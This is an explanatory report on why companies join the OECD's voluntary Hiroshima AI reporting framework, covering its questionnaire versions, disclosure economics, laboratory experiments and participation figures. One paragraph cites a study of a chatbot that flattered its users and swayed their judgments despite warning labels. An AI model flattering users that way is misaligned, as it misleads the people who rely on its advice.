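# Why companies take part in voluntary AI reporting schemes, and what might raise participation

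## What voluntary AI reporting is and how the Hiroshima framework works

In voluntary AI reporting schemes, organisations publish answers to questions about how they manage the risks of their AI systems, though no law requires them to. The main international scheme is the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework, or Hiroshima framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has run it since February 2025 for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have filed reports, and the OECD's *Browse Reports* lists others from the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea.

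Companies face no fine for staying out of a voluntary reporting scheme, so they need a reason to join. Writing the answers takes staff time, and the finished report may show competitors, journalists and regulators where a company's practice is weak. Whether joining is worthwhile depends on how much work the form takes, who checks it, and what the company gets in return.

### Pledges, reports, codes and legal duties

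News about the "commitments" of AI companies tends to run together four things that put very different burdens on a company.

A *pledge* is a promise to report later, so a company that has pledged may not yet have published a report. According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, 13 companies had pledged to report when the OECD launched the framework, including Amazon, Google and SoftBank. Twelve of them had published their reports before the end of April 2025, and Amazon published its report on 31 October.

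A *public report* is a company's answers, published under its own name on a website where customers or journalists can read them and hold the company to them.

A *compliance code* is a text that a company signs to show a regulator that it is meeting a law. One example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. A Hiroshima report does not serve this purpose. The OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", although Ségerie and Salter point out in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that a company can reuse much of the same evidence for both.

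Under *mandatory disclosure*, the law specifies what a company must publish or hand over, and an authority can punish a company that fails to do so. There is therefore little need to ask why companies take part.

### From a summit to a questionnaire

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, and told their ministers to hold talks on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) before the year was out. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for prospective reporters, reprints the instruction, which ranged over copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. On 30 October 2023 the leaders agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, according to the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. (CAIDP is the Center for AI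 and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.)

The code consists of 11 voluntary actions. Developers are to:

1. assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
2. look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release;
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information about incidents;
5. adopt and disclose risk management policies;
6. invest in security;
7. help users recognise AI-made content, for instance by watermarks;
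8. put safety research first;
9. build systems for problems such as climate change and health;
10. support international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

Most of these are matters of degree, and in 2023 outsiders had no organised way of telling whether a company that endorsed the code was doing any of them. G7 ministers discussed this in Trento, Italy, in March 2024, and the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring companies that chose to apply the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The Italian presidency's summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), lists start-ups, global technology companies and universities among the participants, along with AI compliance and auditing firms, which have a commercial interest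 in such questionnaires. It also lists three tasks for the rest of the year. The first two were to check the draft against existing frameworks, so that companies would not have to do the same work twice, and to build an online form. The third was to devise a "brand" to identify the organisations that took part, so recognition was planned as a reward before the scheme was running.

The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025 with a first deadline of 15 April, and has taken reports on a rolling basis since. Its official purpose is to make risk measures transparent and comparable across organisations and to spread good practice, as quoted in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review from two Washington research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Comparability affects companies' incentives because a company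 with strong safeguards gains little from publishing them if readers cannot tell its report from that of a company with weak ones.

### What a company has to do

Under the OECD's rules, an organisation can report only if it is based in a jurisdiction that belongs to the OECD, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that now works jointly with the OECD), or adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. Organisations from some countries outside the OECD are therefore eligible. India, for example, is not an OECD member but belongs to the Global Partnership, and the Indian IT company Infosys has reported.

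Many kinds of organisation in those countries can take part. The OECD's definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, regardless of its size or computing power. The word "advanced" does little to narrow this in practice, judging by the school in Korea.

Next comes the questionnaire. In the first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, it had 39 questions under seven themes:

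- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency about advanced AI systems
- governance and incident management
- ways of marking and tracing AI-made content
- research and investment in safety
- human and global interests, such as digital literacy and the UN's development goals

Most questions were open-ended, with an empty box for the answer. A typical one began, "What practices does your organization use to identify and evaluate risks". Some items combined several questions. One under the first theme asked three: whether the company measures risk and with what caveats, whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards them for doing so. An item on security had five sub-questions, ranging from the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to whether the company has a programme for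 detecting insider threats.

The OECD set no page limit and let each company choose whether to write about one model or the whole firm. Bogen and colleagues found that the first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* puts the time needed to complete the form at roughly three to four hours, "depending on the availability of information and internal coordination". Four hours is plausible for someone who already has every answer to hand, but in a large company somebody has to collect answers from the security team, the lawyers, and the people who train and sell the models, then get the text approved. The OECD seems to recognise this, since it offers the form as a Word document for circulation inside the company, though official answers must go through the website. Bogen and colleagues also heard that the form's openness added time, because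 a company had to work out what to include.

Participating organizations must answer every question, but they can answer "not applicable." TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, did so for several sections, saying that it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

In the last step of the first version, the company ticked a box to confirm that, to the best of its knowledge, its information was accurate and truthful when submitted. The questionnaire had no place for an auditor's opinion or a named executive's signature.

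The OECD then publishes the report in full. It does not redact anything, so companies must leave out confidential material themselves. The rules require a new report at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for additional answers in between. The OECD words the yearly rule more softly in its announcements. For example, the one for the current version, OECD (2026), only invites organisations to update annually.

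### What the OECD checks

Before a report counts as complete, the OECD's secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links and other supporting materials open.

The OECD does not assess the substance of a report. If a company writes that an independent team tests every model before release, the OECD does not check whether this is true. A report could therefore pass all three checks and be entirely false. The OECD openly acknowledges this, and its current disclaimer goes further than its earlier rules by making the company solely responsible for accuracy. The rules let the OECD request supporting information that it would not publish, but they do not tie this power to any check on whether an answer is true.

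Under the scheme, no one outside the company verifies what it reports. That keeps the cost of reporting down and probably makes lawyers less nervous about agreeing to it. But careless companies can write the same sentences as careful ones, so readers need other evidence to tell them apart.

### What a reporter receives, and how it can lose it

A company that commits to the code of conduct and completes the questionnaire has its name, logo and report listed on an OECD web page, under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. The OECD states that the listing does not endorse the company's practices or AI systems, or certify that the company complies with the code. A sales team can therefore tell customers that the company has reported, but not that the OECD has approved its practices or systems.

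There are four grounds on which the OECD may remove a company:

1. It turns out not to have its base in an eligible jurisdiction.
2. It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
3. It does not respond in time to a request for additional answers.
4. It acted out of line with its own report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

The secretariat can settle the first three grounds from its own files. Only the fourth bears on honesty, and it is the hardest to apply. Because the OECD does not examine the substance of reports, the evidence would have to come from outside, such as a leak, a court case or an incident that contradicts what the company wrote. The same grounds appear in the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* from the 2026 pilot, and neither version sets out a complaints procedure or names anyone who would investigate. Sanctions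 are optional, since the word used throughout is "may", and the heaviest is loss of the listing.

It is hard to tell how strictly the OECD applies even the simple grounds. At the end of November 2026, its public list of reports still had April 2025 entries from SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, and no later report from either. But the list is an archive, separate from the brand listing, so the old entries do not prove that the OECD has waived the yearly rule.

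### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The revision kept the seven themes but changed most of the content under them. Its stated aim was to bring in more kinds of organisation, especially small and medium-sized firms.

Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a company now starts by selecting one or more roles. Model developers build and train models, application developers turn models into products, and deployers put those products to use. The framework tags each question with the roles it suits. This addresses a complaint that deployers struggled with questions about training data they had never seen, but it reduces the work only modestly. Of the 31 numbered questions, the OECD recommends 30 to model developers and 22 to deployers,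 and most of the 31 have lettered follow-up questions.

The questionnaire now combines tick-boxes with free text. The clearest example is an old item that asked three things at once. One of them, whether a company rewards people who report flaws, is now a separate question. Companies tick which of seven kinds of programme they run, including cash "bug bounties", legal protection for people who disclose vulnerabilities, and research grants, and must then give details or a link. In the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo explain that the mix lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

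Checkboxes also make omissions easier to interpret. If a company leaves a practice out of an open answer, it may lack the practice or may not have thought to mention it. An empty box next to a named practice suggests a "no" much more strongly, although on cybersecurity and secure testing a company may skip the boxes and describe its approach in general terms. The drawback is that a list of boxes shows a company what a good answer looks like, and ticking a box is much easier than inventing a convincing paragraph. Nobody checks the substance of the answers, so the scheme relies on the free text to discourage false ticks.

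**AI agents.** The first questionnaire had no questions specifically about agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with some independence, using tools such as a browser or a company's databases. Version 2.0 has a question on whether the organisation builds or deploys them and, if so, which controls it uses: limits on what the agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, or logs. Organisations can also answer "Not currently implemented", a rare option that lets them report a gap. According to Russo and Choi in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy agents, so the question was overdue.

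The OECD describes the new version as simpler and more structured, particularly with small and medium-sized enterprises in mind. However, the questionnaire has no short form. A start-up with eight employees gets the same document as a company with two hundred thousand, so the simplification has to come from the role tags and the boxes. An optional question on company size, with four bands from under 10 employees to 250 or more, at least makes it possible to see later which sizes of company took part.

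Some changes in version 2.0 made the form more demanding. It has a new question on how a company decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable, which is hard to answer even for the largest developers. It also has a new optional question on the staff time and yearly expense that go into compliance activities. If enough companies answer it, outsiders could estimate the cost from reported figures instead of guessing.

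### The three usual incentives

People who argue for taking part tend to cite the same three rewards.

A public report can help a company's reputation by showing customers, governments and future employees that the company takes AI risk seriously. Salesforce, an American business software company that reported early, makes this case in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

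Buyers could favour suppliers that report. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues recommended this to governments and large deployers, but they had not found it in practice.

Filling in the Hiroshima framework's form makes departments agree on who is responsible for what. Many of the 11 organisations that reported early and were interviewed for the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* valued this agreement as much as the published report.

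## What economic theory and laboratory experiments say about voluntary disclosure

Reporting can improve a company's reputation or make buyers prefer it only if outsiders treat the company differently from those that do not report. Economists have studied when this happens since the late 1970s, mostly in markets where sellers know the quality of their product and buyers do not. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, nearly every firm publishes what it knows even when no law requires it, because buyers take silence as a bad sign, but AI reporting meets few of those conditions.

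### Why silence should unravel

The standard form of the argument, which economists call unravelling, comes from two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose AI firms are spread evenly along a scale of product safety from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. If every firm stays silent, buyers cannot tell them apart and pay each one 50. A firm at 90 loses 40 by staying silent, so it publishes, and so does every other firm above 50. Buyers then infer that the silent firms are between 0 and 50, and pay them 25. Now every firm above 25 publishes, and buyers pay the remaining silent firms 12.5. This continues until every firm except the least safe has published.

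These rounds need not happen one at a time. Buyers who follow the reasoning to its end will assume the worst about any silent firm from the start. Most of the pressure to report falls on mediocre firms. A firm at 30 reports, even though 30 is unimpressive, so that buyers do not mistake it for a firm at 10.

The argument assumes that reporting is free, that buyers read the reports, that everyone knows the firm has something to report, and that the reports are true. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, a firm may keep quiet but may not lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later paper in the same tradition, attributes this to antifraud law strong enough to keep sellers honest. So even the optimistic result relies on a law that punishes false reports, though it doesn't require firms to report.

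### What happens when reporting costs something

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 showed that a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) recounts. It stops because the gains from disclosing shrink towards the bottom of the scale. A firm at 90 gains a lot by leaving the silent group, but a firm at 8 gains so little that even a small bill for staff time keeps it from disclosing.

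The example above can show how much this matters, though its numbers are illustrative and not estimates for any real market. Suppose reporting costs a firm *c*, in the same units as the price, and brings an internal benefit *b*, such as clearer responsibilities. A share *r* of buyers reads reports. The rest pay every firm 50, so they don't affect a firm's decision to report.

If firms below some threshold *t* stay silent, readers pay a silent firm the average of that group, which is *t*/2. A firm of quality *q* that reports gets *q* from the readers instead. Its gain from reporting is therefore

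*r* × (*q* − *t*/2) + *b* − *c*.

The firm exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way. Setting *q* equal to *t* and the gain to zero gives

*t* = 2(*c* − *b*)/*r*.

Every firm above *t* reports and every firm below it does not.

| Situation | Cost *c* | Internal benefit *b* | Share of buyers who read, *r* | Threshold *t* | Share of firms that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads | 10 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 80% |
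| Half read | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 40 | 60% |
| A quarter read | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 80 | 20% |
| Few read | 10 | 0 | 0.15 | above 100 | none |
| Half read, with an internal benefit | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 80% |

Participation falls faster as the share of buyers who read the reports shrinks. When that share drops from all to half, a fifth of all firms leave the scheme. When it drops from half to a quarter, another two fifths leave, and below a fifth no firm takes part. If 15 in every 100 buyers read the reports, even a perfect firm that reports alone earns only 7.5 more (0.15 times the 50 points between its true quality and the average), which does not cover a reporting cost of 10. Cutting that cost to 8 would still leave the scheme empty, while the same cut would bring in a few more firms if every buyer read the reports.

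If the internal benefit *b* is at least as large as the cost *c*, every firm reports, even if no customer ever reads the reports. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the more general point that a cost prevents unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefits of disclosing. Many of the early reporters interviewed for the OECD seem to have had an internal benefit. Such a benefit also makes a report a weaker sign of quality. If some firms report because it helps them run their business, and others don't because they already have good internal processes, a buyer can no longer take a missing report as a sign of poor safety.

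*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models firms that hold accurate observations of something that keeps changing and differ only in how old those observations are. When certifying an observation costs anything, firms with fresh observations certify them and firms with stale ones do not. AI models change every few months, so this might be one reason for a company to report once and then skip the yearly update. The paper is not about AI reporting, though, and nobody seems to have tested the idea there.

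### When silence has an innocent explanation

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a firm may be silent because it has nothing to disclose. If buyers cannot tell such a firm from one that is hiding bad results, they cannot assume the worst of every silent firm, so firms with bad results can benefit from staying silent.

If reporting in the example is free again, but one firm in five has never tested its product and cannot prove this, buyers pay a silent firm about 31, because some silent firms are merely untested and have average quality. A firm whose tests came out below that, at 25 for example, is better off saying nothing. If half the firms are untested, the threshold rises to about 41. So a good number of firms stay out even when reporting is free and buyers are perfectly rational.

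AI buyers often cannot tell why a company has not reported. A mid-sized software company without a Hiroshima report may have poor safeguards, or its staff may never have heard of the scheme. A company based outside the eligible countries cannot report even if it wants to. Such innocent explanations are much less plausible for a company that has publicly pledged to report, or that reported last year and then stopped. A pledge therefore has some use even before a report follows, because buyers can no longer explain later silence by assuming the company had not heard of the scheme.

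The same model also provides an argument for voluntary schemes, because a firm that can hide a bad result has more reason to run the test. When half the firms are untested, a firm that tests gets a price of about 59 on average, because it publishes good results and hides bad ones, while an untested firm gets 41. If the law required every tested firm to publish, a firm that tested would get 50 on average, the same as a firm that admitted it had not tested, so the commercial reason to test would disappear. This is only a weak argument against mandatory disclosure, since the model leaves out the main reason to test an AI system, which is to find and fix faults. But it does mean that a duty to publish test results works badly without a duty to run the tests.

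### When nobody checks the claims

The theory differs most from AI reporting in assuming that firms that disclose tell the truth. In Grossman's model, a firm at 30 can say "30" or say nothing, but a company answering the Hiroshima questionnaire can write whatever it likes because nobody checks its answers.

*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes how unravelling breaks down when information is only partly verifiable, meaning that some firms have no message that is guaranteed to set them apart from all the others, whatever the reader believes. A safety questionnaire has this problem wherever a less careful company can easily copy a careful company's answer.

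In the version of the example where everyone reads the reports, reporting costs 10, the threshold is 20 and a silent firm receives 10. If the firm instead files a false report that convinces readers its quality is 100, it receives 100 and pays 10 to report, which leaves it 80 better off than if it had stayed silent. The expected penalty must therefore be at least 80 to deter it. If only one false report in ten is detected, the penalty for that one must be at least 800, which is eight times the price of the best product on the market. Removal from the OECD's list is a far smaller penalty. Courts, journalists and angry customers may add to it, but they would have to add a great deal to deter the firm.

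Without a sufficient penalty, weak firms copy the strong ones. Readers who expect this stop paying extra for a report, so the strong firms lose their commercial reason to write one. Only firms whose internal benefit covers the cost still report. Verification discourages firms by raising the cost of taking part, but it also creates the reward that would attract the better ones. Which effect is larger depends on how much buyers care.

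Besides punishing lies, a scheme can ask for things that are much easier for a careful company to provide than for a careless one, which economists call signalling. A public bug bounty is a decent example. A company that pays strangers for every flaw they find will pay little if its product is sound and a lot if it has many flaws, so a careless company has a reason not to offer one. A reader can also check a link to the bounty programme in a minute. Long descriptive answers are less useful for telling companies apart, since a careless company can produce forty smooth pages about as easily as a careful one. This gives some reason to think that version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire, which asks for links, can separate companies better than the first version, though how much better depends on whether anyone follows the links.

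### What people do in the laboratory

This reasoning assumes that readers draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. Experimental economists have tested that assumption with a game simple enough that nothing else should affect the result.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, paired "senders" with "receivers". The sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and decides whether to show it to the receiver, who then guesses the number. The computer displays either the true number or nothing, so the sender cannot lie. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is, and senders earn more the higher the guess. Showing the number costs nothing, and receivers know that the sender has one. Theory predicts that senders will show every number except perhaps a 1, and that receivers will guess 1 when they are shown nothing.

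Senders instead showed high numbers and hid low ones. How much they hid tracked their beliefs about what receivers would guess, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders hid a number, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

In a replication, *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) ran nearly the same game with undergraduates at the University of Maryland in 2022. The 60 students in the basic version kept the same role for 50 rounds, played with a random anonymous partner each round, and learned their earnings only at the end. The main difference from the original was that receivers could guess only whole numbers. Under the payoff formula, a sender earned about 70 cents more when the receiver guessed 5 instead of 1.

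| Secret number | How often senders showed it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 95% |

Overall, senders showed 57% of the numbers. When they showed nothing, receivers guessed 2.25 on average, but the hidden numbers averaged 1.79, going by the counts in the paper. Receivers were suspicious but still guessed too high, so a sender holding a 2 did slightly better by hiding it.

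The guesses amount to a mixture of roughly 60% correct inference and 40% naive belief that a hidden number is average. To add the same naivety to the AI market example, suppose that everyone reads and reporting costs 10, but half the readers think a silent firm has average quality. Those readers pay silent firms 50 instead of *t*/2. The threshold then satisfies *t* − (*t*/4 + 25) = 10, so *t* rises from 20 to about 47, and only 53% of firms report, down from 80%. With 40% naive readers, the threshold would be about 43. Even if reporting were free, the bottom third of firms would stay silent if half the readers were naive. Students guessing numbers are in a very different position from companies judging suppliers, so the 40% should not be taken as a measurement of anything outside the laboratory.

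Naive readers only partly explain why unravelling is incomplete. Farina and Leccese mention a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which unravelling was incomplete even though a computer played the receiver, so nobody on that side could be naive. Some people apparently fail to work out that they would be better off disclosing. Companies may make the same mistake, particularly small ones that have never thought about how their absence from a list looks.

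**Feedback increases disclosure.** Farina and Leccese recount that in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment, disclosure rose over the rounds when players learned the results of each one, and came close to complete when they also switched between the two roles. They also cite a study of the American streetcar industry in the 1890s, where learning increased disclosure too. A VoxEU column about the original experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". That is harder in AI safety than in a laboratory, because a supplier with weak safeguards may go years without a visible failure, and buyers rarely find out how good a silent supplier's safeguards were.

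**More questions bring out more bad news.** Farina and Leccese mainly studied what happens when the sender has two secret numbers and can show both, one or neither, which is closer to a questionnaire with many items. Senders now showed 33% of their 1s and 2s, up from 17%. In more than a third of rounds they showed one number and hid the other, and the hidden number was almost never the higher one.

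Senders revealed more because they mistakenly expected receivers to become more suspicious when they saw one number beside a conspicuous blank. Receivers' average guess for a hidden number actually rose, to 2.58, although the hidden numbers averaged only about 1.87.

This result is encouraging in the short run for a scheme like the Hiroshima framework. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 may draw more admissions than open questions did, just because companies imagine a reader who will notice a blank. Over several years, though, companies may learn that nobody noticed, and the effect may fade. The experiment gave participants no feedback, so it cannot show how long the fear of being noticed lasts.

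**A good reputation can weaken the incentive to disclose.** In *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026), receivers also saw a public signal related to the sender's private information. Senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, because receivers who saw no disclosure relied on the signal and guessed higher. Sometimes receivers ended up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was largest when the signal was moderately informative, because it was accurate enough to shape beliefs but too imprecise to replace the missing disclosure.

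Buyers can see many signals of this kind about AI companies, such as benchmark scores, famous customers and general prestige. These are probably poor evidence of how a company handles incidents or protects its model weights. If buyers nonetheless treat a well-known firm as safe, that firm has less to gain from a report than an unknown competitor does, which would make it less likely to report. Political attention pushes well-known firms towards reporting, but the laboratory game has no equivalent of it.

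### Do people respond to labels on AI?

The number game tests inference without any real subject matter. A second group of experiments uses AI as the subject and tests whether seeing a label, a certificate or a quality score changes people's opinions or choices. The results vary a lot.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a market. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten. Some systems were "lemons", low-quality products that look like good ones. The researchers varied the number of lemons and what participants could see. One group saw no information about quality. Another saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which affected how well the system would generalise. A comparison group, in the market with the most lemons,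 saw both.

Showing accuracy alone helped people avoid bad systems, and the improvement was large enough to make up for a doubling in the number of bad systems. It helped less when bad systems dominated the market. Even with complete information, when participants could see exactly which systems were right 90% of the time, they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to those systems.

In the experiment, partial disclosure led people to choose better AI systems but did not increase the total amount they delegated to AI. In a market like that, a strong firm that discloses gains customers by taking them from weaker firms. Some companies therefore benefit from reporting, while the others have reason to hope that the scheme stays obscure. However, the experiment imposed disclosure, and all the scores were true. It shows what buyers can do with a short, reliable number, whereas a company's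 report can run to 60 pages and nobody has checked it.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that a simple "trustworthy AI" label raised people's trust in a system and their stated intention to use it. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a bare one. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. Unravelling needs this spillover, because it puts systems without a label at a disadvantage. The evidence is fairly thin, however. The first experiment had 128 volunteers recruited through social media and direct messages, two thirds of them living in Germany, and it measured what people said they intended to do.

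Against this, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser, some that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences, and others read neither. Trust barely differed between the groups. The median investment was higher with the mathematically verified adviser, at €65,000 against €50,000, but this difference was only descriptive. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust far more than the assurance did.

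Differences in what people already believed may explain part of the disagreement. Tausch and colleagues describe one explanation for the null results, a "trust tipping point" above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the product enough. This resembles Chen and Jin's finding about favourable signals and has the same awkward implication for the largest AI companies. A label's effect also depends on who issues it. Officials respect the OECD, but most consumers probably don't know it, and the OECD states that its listing is not an endorsement. An accurate description of the Hiroshima listing is therefore weaker than any label in these studies, so experiments on certificates give a rough upper limit on how much the listing could improve a company's public image.

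People's attitudes also change more easily than their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users. A banner disclosing only that the system was an AI had no detectable effect. More explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to stop its advice from swaying them. If a blunt warning during the conversation does so little, a report on a separate website is unlikely to change how ordinary users behave.

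*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an encouraging result for supporters of verification. In its experiment, people could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the theoretically optimal amount, and people who chose the personalised service tended to bid more than the label was worth to them. So people will pay for assurance when it removes the risk entirely. According to the paper, many real labels cannot send so strong a signal. A company's own description of its security practices is certainly a weaker signal than the guarantee in the experiment.

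### From students to procurement departments

Most customers who might read a Hiroshima report are businesses and public bodies, and none of these experiments studied them. The effects found in the experiments could be stronger or weaker among these customers.

Professional buyers have more reason to be careful than a student with 70 cents at stake. They buy repeatedly, employ security specialists, and can compare notes with other customers. If feedback and experience make people more suspicious of silence, as in Jin, Luca and Martin's game, procurement departments ought to judge silence better than students do. They might count as more sophisticated readers in the example, which would lower the threshold and lead more firms to disclose.

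But a business customer has options that the laboratory receiver lacks. It can send the supplier its own questionnaire, ask for test results under a confidentiality agreement, try the product on its own data, or write a warranty into the contract. Grossman's paper dealt with warranties alongside disclosure for good reason. A supplier that must pay if its product fails has backed its claim with money, which a public report does not require. A buyer who already has private answers has little use for the public report and will not think worse of a supplier that never published one. In the example, such a customer counts as a non-reader even though it is very well informed. A low *r* among large corporate buyers would then suggest that they have better sources of information, and more publicity for the reports would not change that.

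Smaller business customers seem a more promising audience. They often lack the bargaining power to demand private answers and the staff to evaluate them, so a free public report could save them work. But they are also the buyers least likely to read 60 pages. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' study did well with a single accurate score, which suggests that a short, comparable summary would help these customers more than extra text, provided somebody has checked it.

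Laboratory experiments can show whether a mechanism works under favourable conditions. In the number game, disclosure is free, senders cannot lie, everyone knows there is something to disclose, and the message is a single digit. Even then, without feedback, senders withheld more than two fifths of their numbers. The fear of looking bad is therefore unlikely to bring full participation in a scheme where reporting takes staff time, nobody checks the claims, and many customers do not know that the reports exist. The experiments cannot show how many companies will take part, or how much a particular bank or hospital would pay for a supplier that reports, because those depend on the actual companies and customers involved.

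## Who takes part and who does not

By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had filed at least one report under the Hiroshima framework. Twenty-five filed in the first round, which ran through 2025, and 35 have filed under version 2.0. Sixteen filed in both. The net increase of ten between rounds came entirely from France, which went from no reports to ten, while the total for all other countries stayed at 25.

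### The first round

Participation in the scheme grew quickly at first and then slowed. By the end of April 2025, less than three months after opening, the scheme had the 19 reports that the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Only six more organisations joined in the next eight months: TELUS Digital in May; Milestone (a Danish video software company), Amazon, Hitachi and the Japanese AI company ABEJA in the autumn; and Infosys on 29 December.

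The table uses the OECD's public list as it stood on 30 November 2026.

| Country | First round | Version 2.0 | First-time reporters under version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 | 10 |
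| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** | **19** |

Bogen and colleagues analysed the first 24 reports, before Infosys filed its own. Two thirds of the 24 came from Japan and the United States, and none came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, which are also G7 members.

Eighteen of those 24 organisations had 250 or more employees. Three were medium-sized, among them the Korean school, and three had fewer than ten employees. None had 10 to 49 employees, the range where one would expect to find many AI start-ups. If reporting takes a fixed amount of work, it would produce this sort of skew, since the same few days of staff time weigh more on a small firm. But large firms also have policy departments that hear about OECD questionnaires, so the skew doesn't show that the workload is the obstacle.

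The G7 wrote its code for developers of advanced AI, but only eight of the 24 organisations that filed reports wrote mainly as developers. Six wrote as deployers, and the other ten took a mixed or different approach. The 24 included several telecoms operators and IT services firms. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework reportedly filed a report.

Meta, xAI, IBM and Nvidia did not file a report in either round. Neither did Mistral, the best-known French model developer, although it has pledged to. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot report, because China is outside the groups of countries whose organisations are eligible.

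### Who came back

Sixteen of the 25 companies that reported in the first round have filed again, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and six of the nine Japanese companies. A second report is better evidence than a first that a company finds reporting worthwhile, because by then the company knows how much work it takes and what the benefits are.

Nine companies have not renewed: ABEJA, AI21 Labs (an Israeli model developer), Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education service. On 30 November, all nine were past the twelve-month mark, ABEJA by only 12 days but six others by at least half a year. TELUS Digital may not belong on this list, since its parent company TELUS did renew and could be reporting for both.

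Large companies renewed somewhat more often than the rest (13 of 19, compared with 3 of 6). With only six organisations in the second group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Pledges and reports

All 13 companies that pledged at the launch went on to report. When the OECD released version 2.0 in May 2026, it published a list of 56 organisations that had promised to report, but only 21 of them had done so six months later.

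Companies that had reported before were much more likely to keep the new promise. Of the 16 companies that had reported in the first round, 11 kept it, compared with 10 of the 40 that had never reported.

| Organisations that pledged in May 2026 | Number | Reported by 30 November | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had reported before | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Had never reported | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| **All** | **56** | **21** | **38%** |

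The 35 that had not yet reported as pledged include Mistral, the IT companies Capgemini and Sopra Steria, the online retailer Zalando, and Amazon and SoftBank, which had both kept their first pledge. Another 14 organisations, among them Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, reported without being on the pledge list. The list was therefore a poor guide to who would report.

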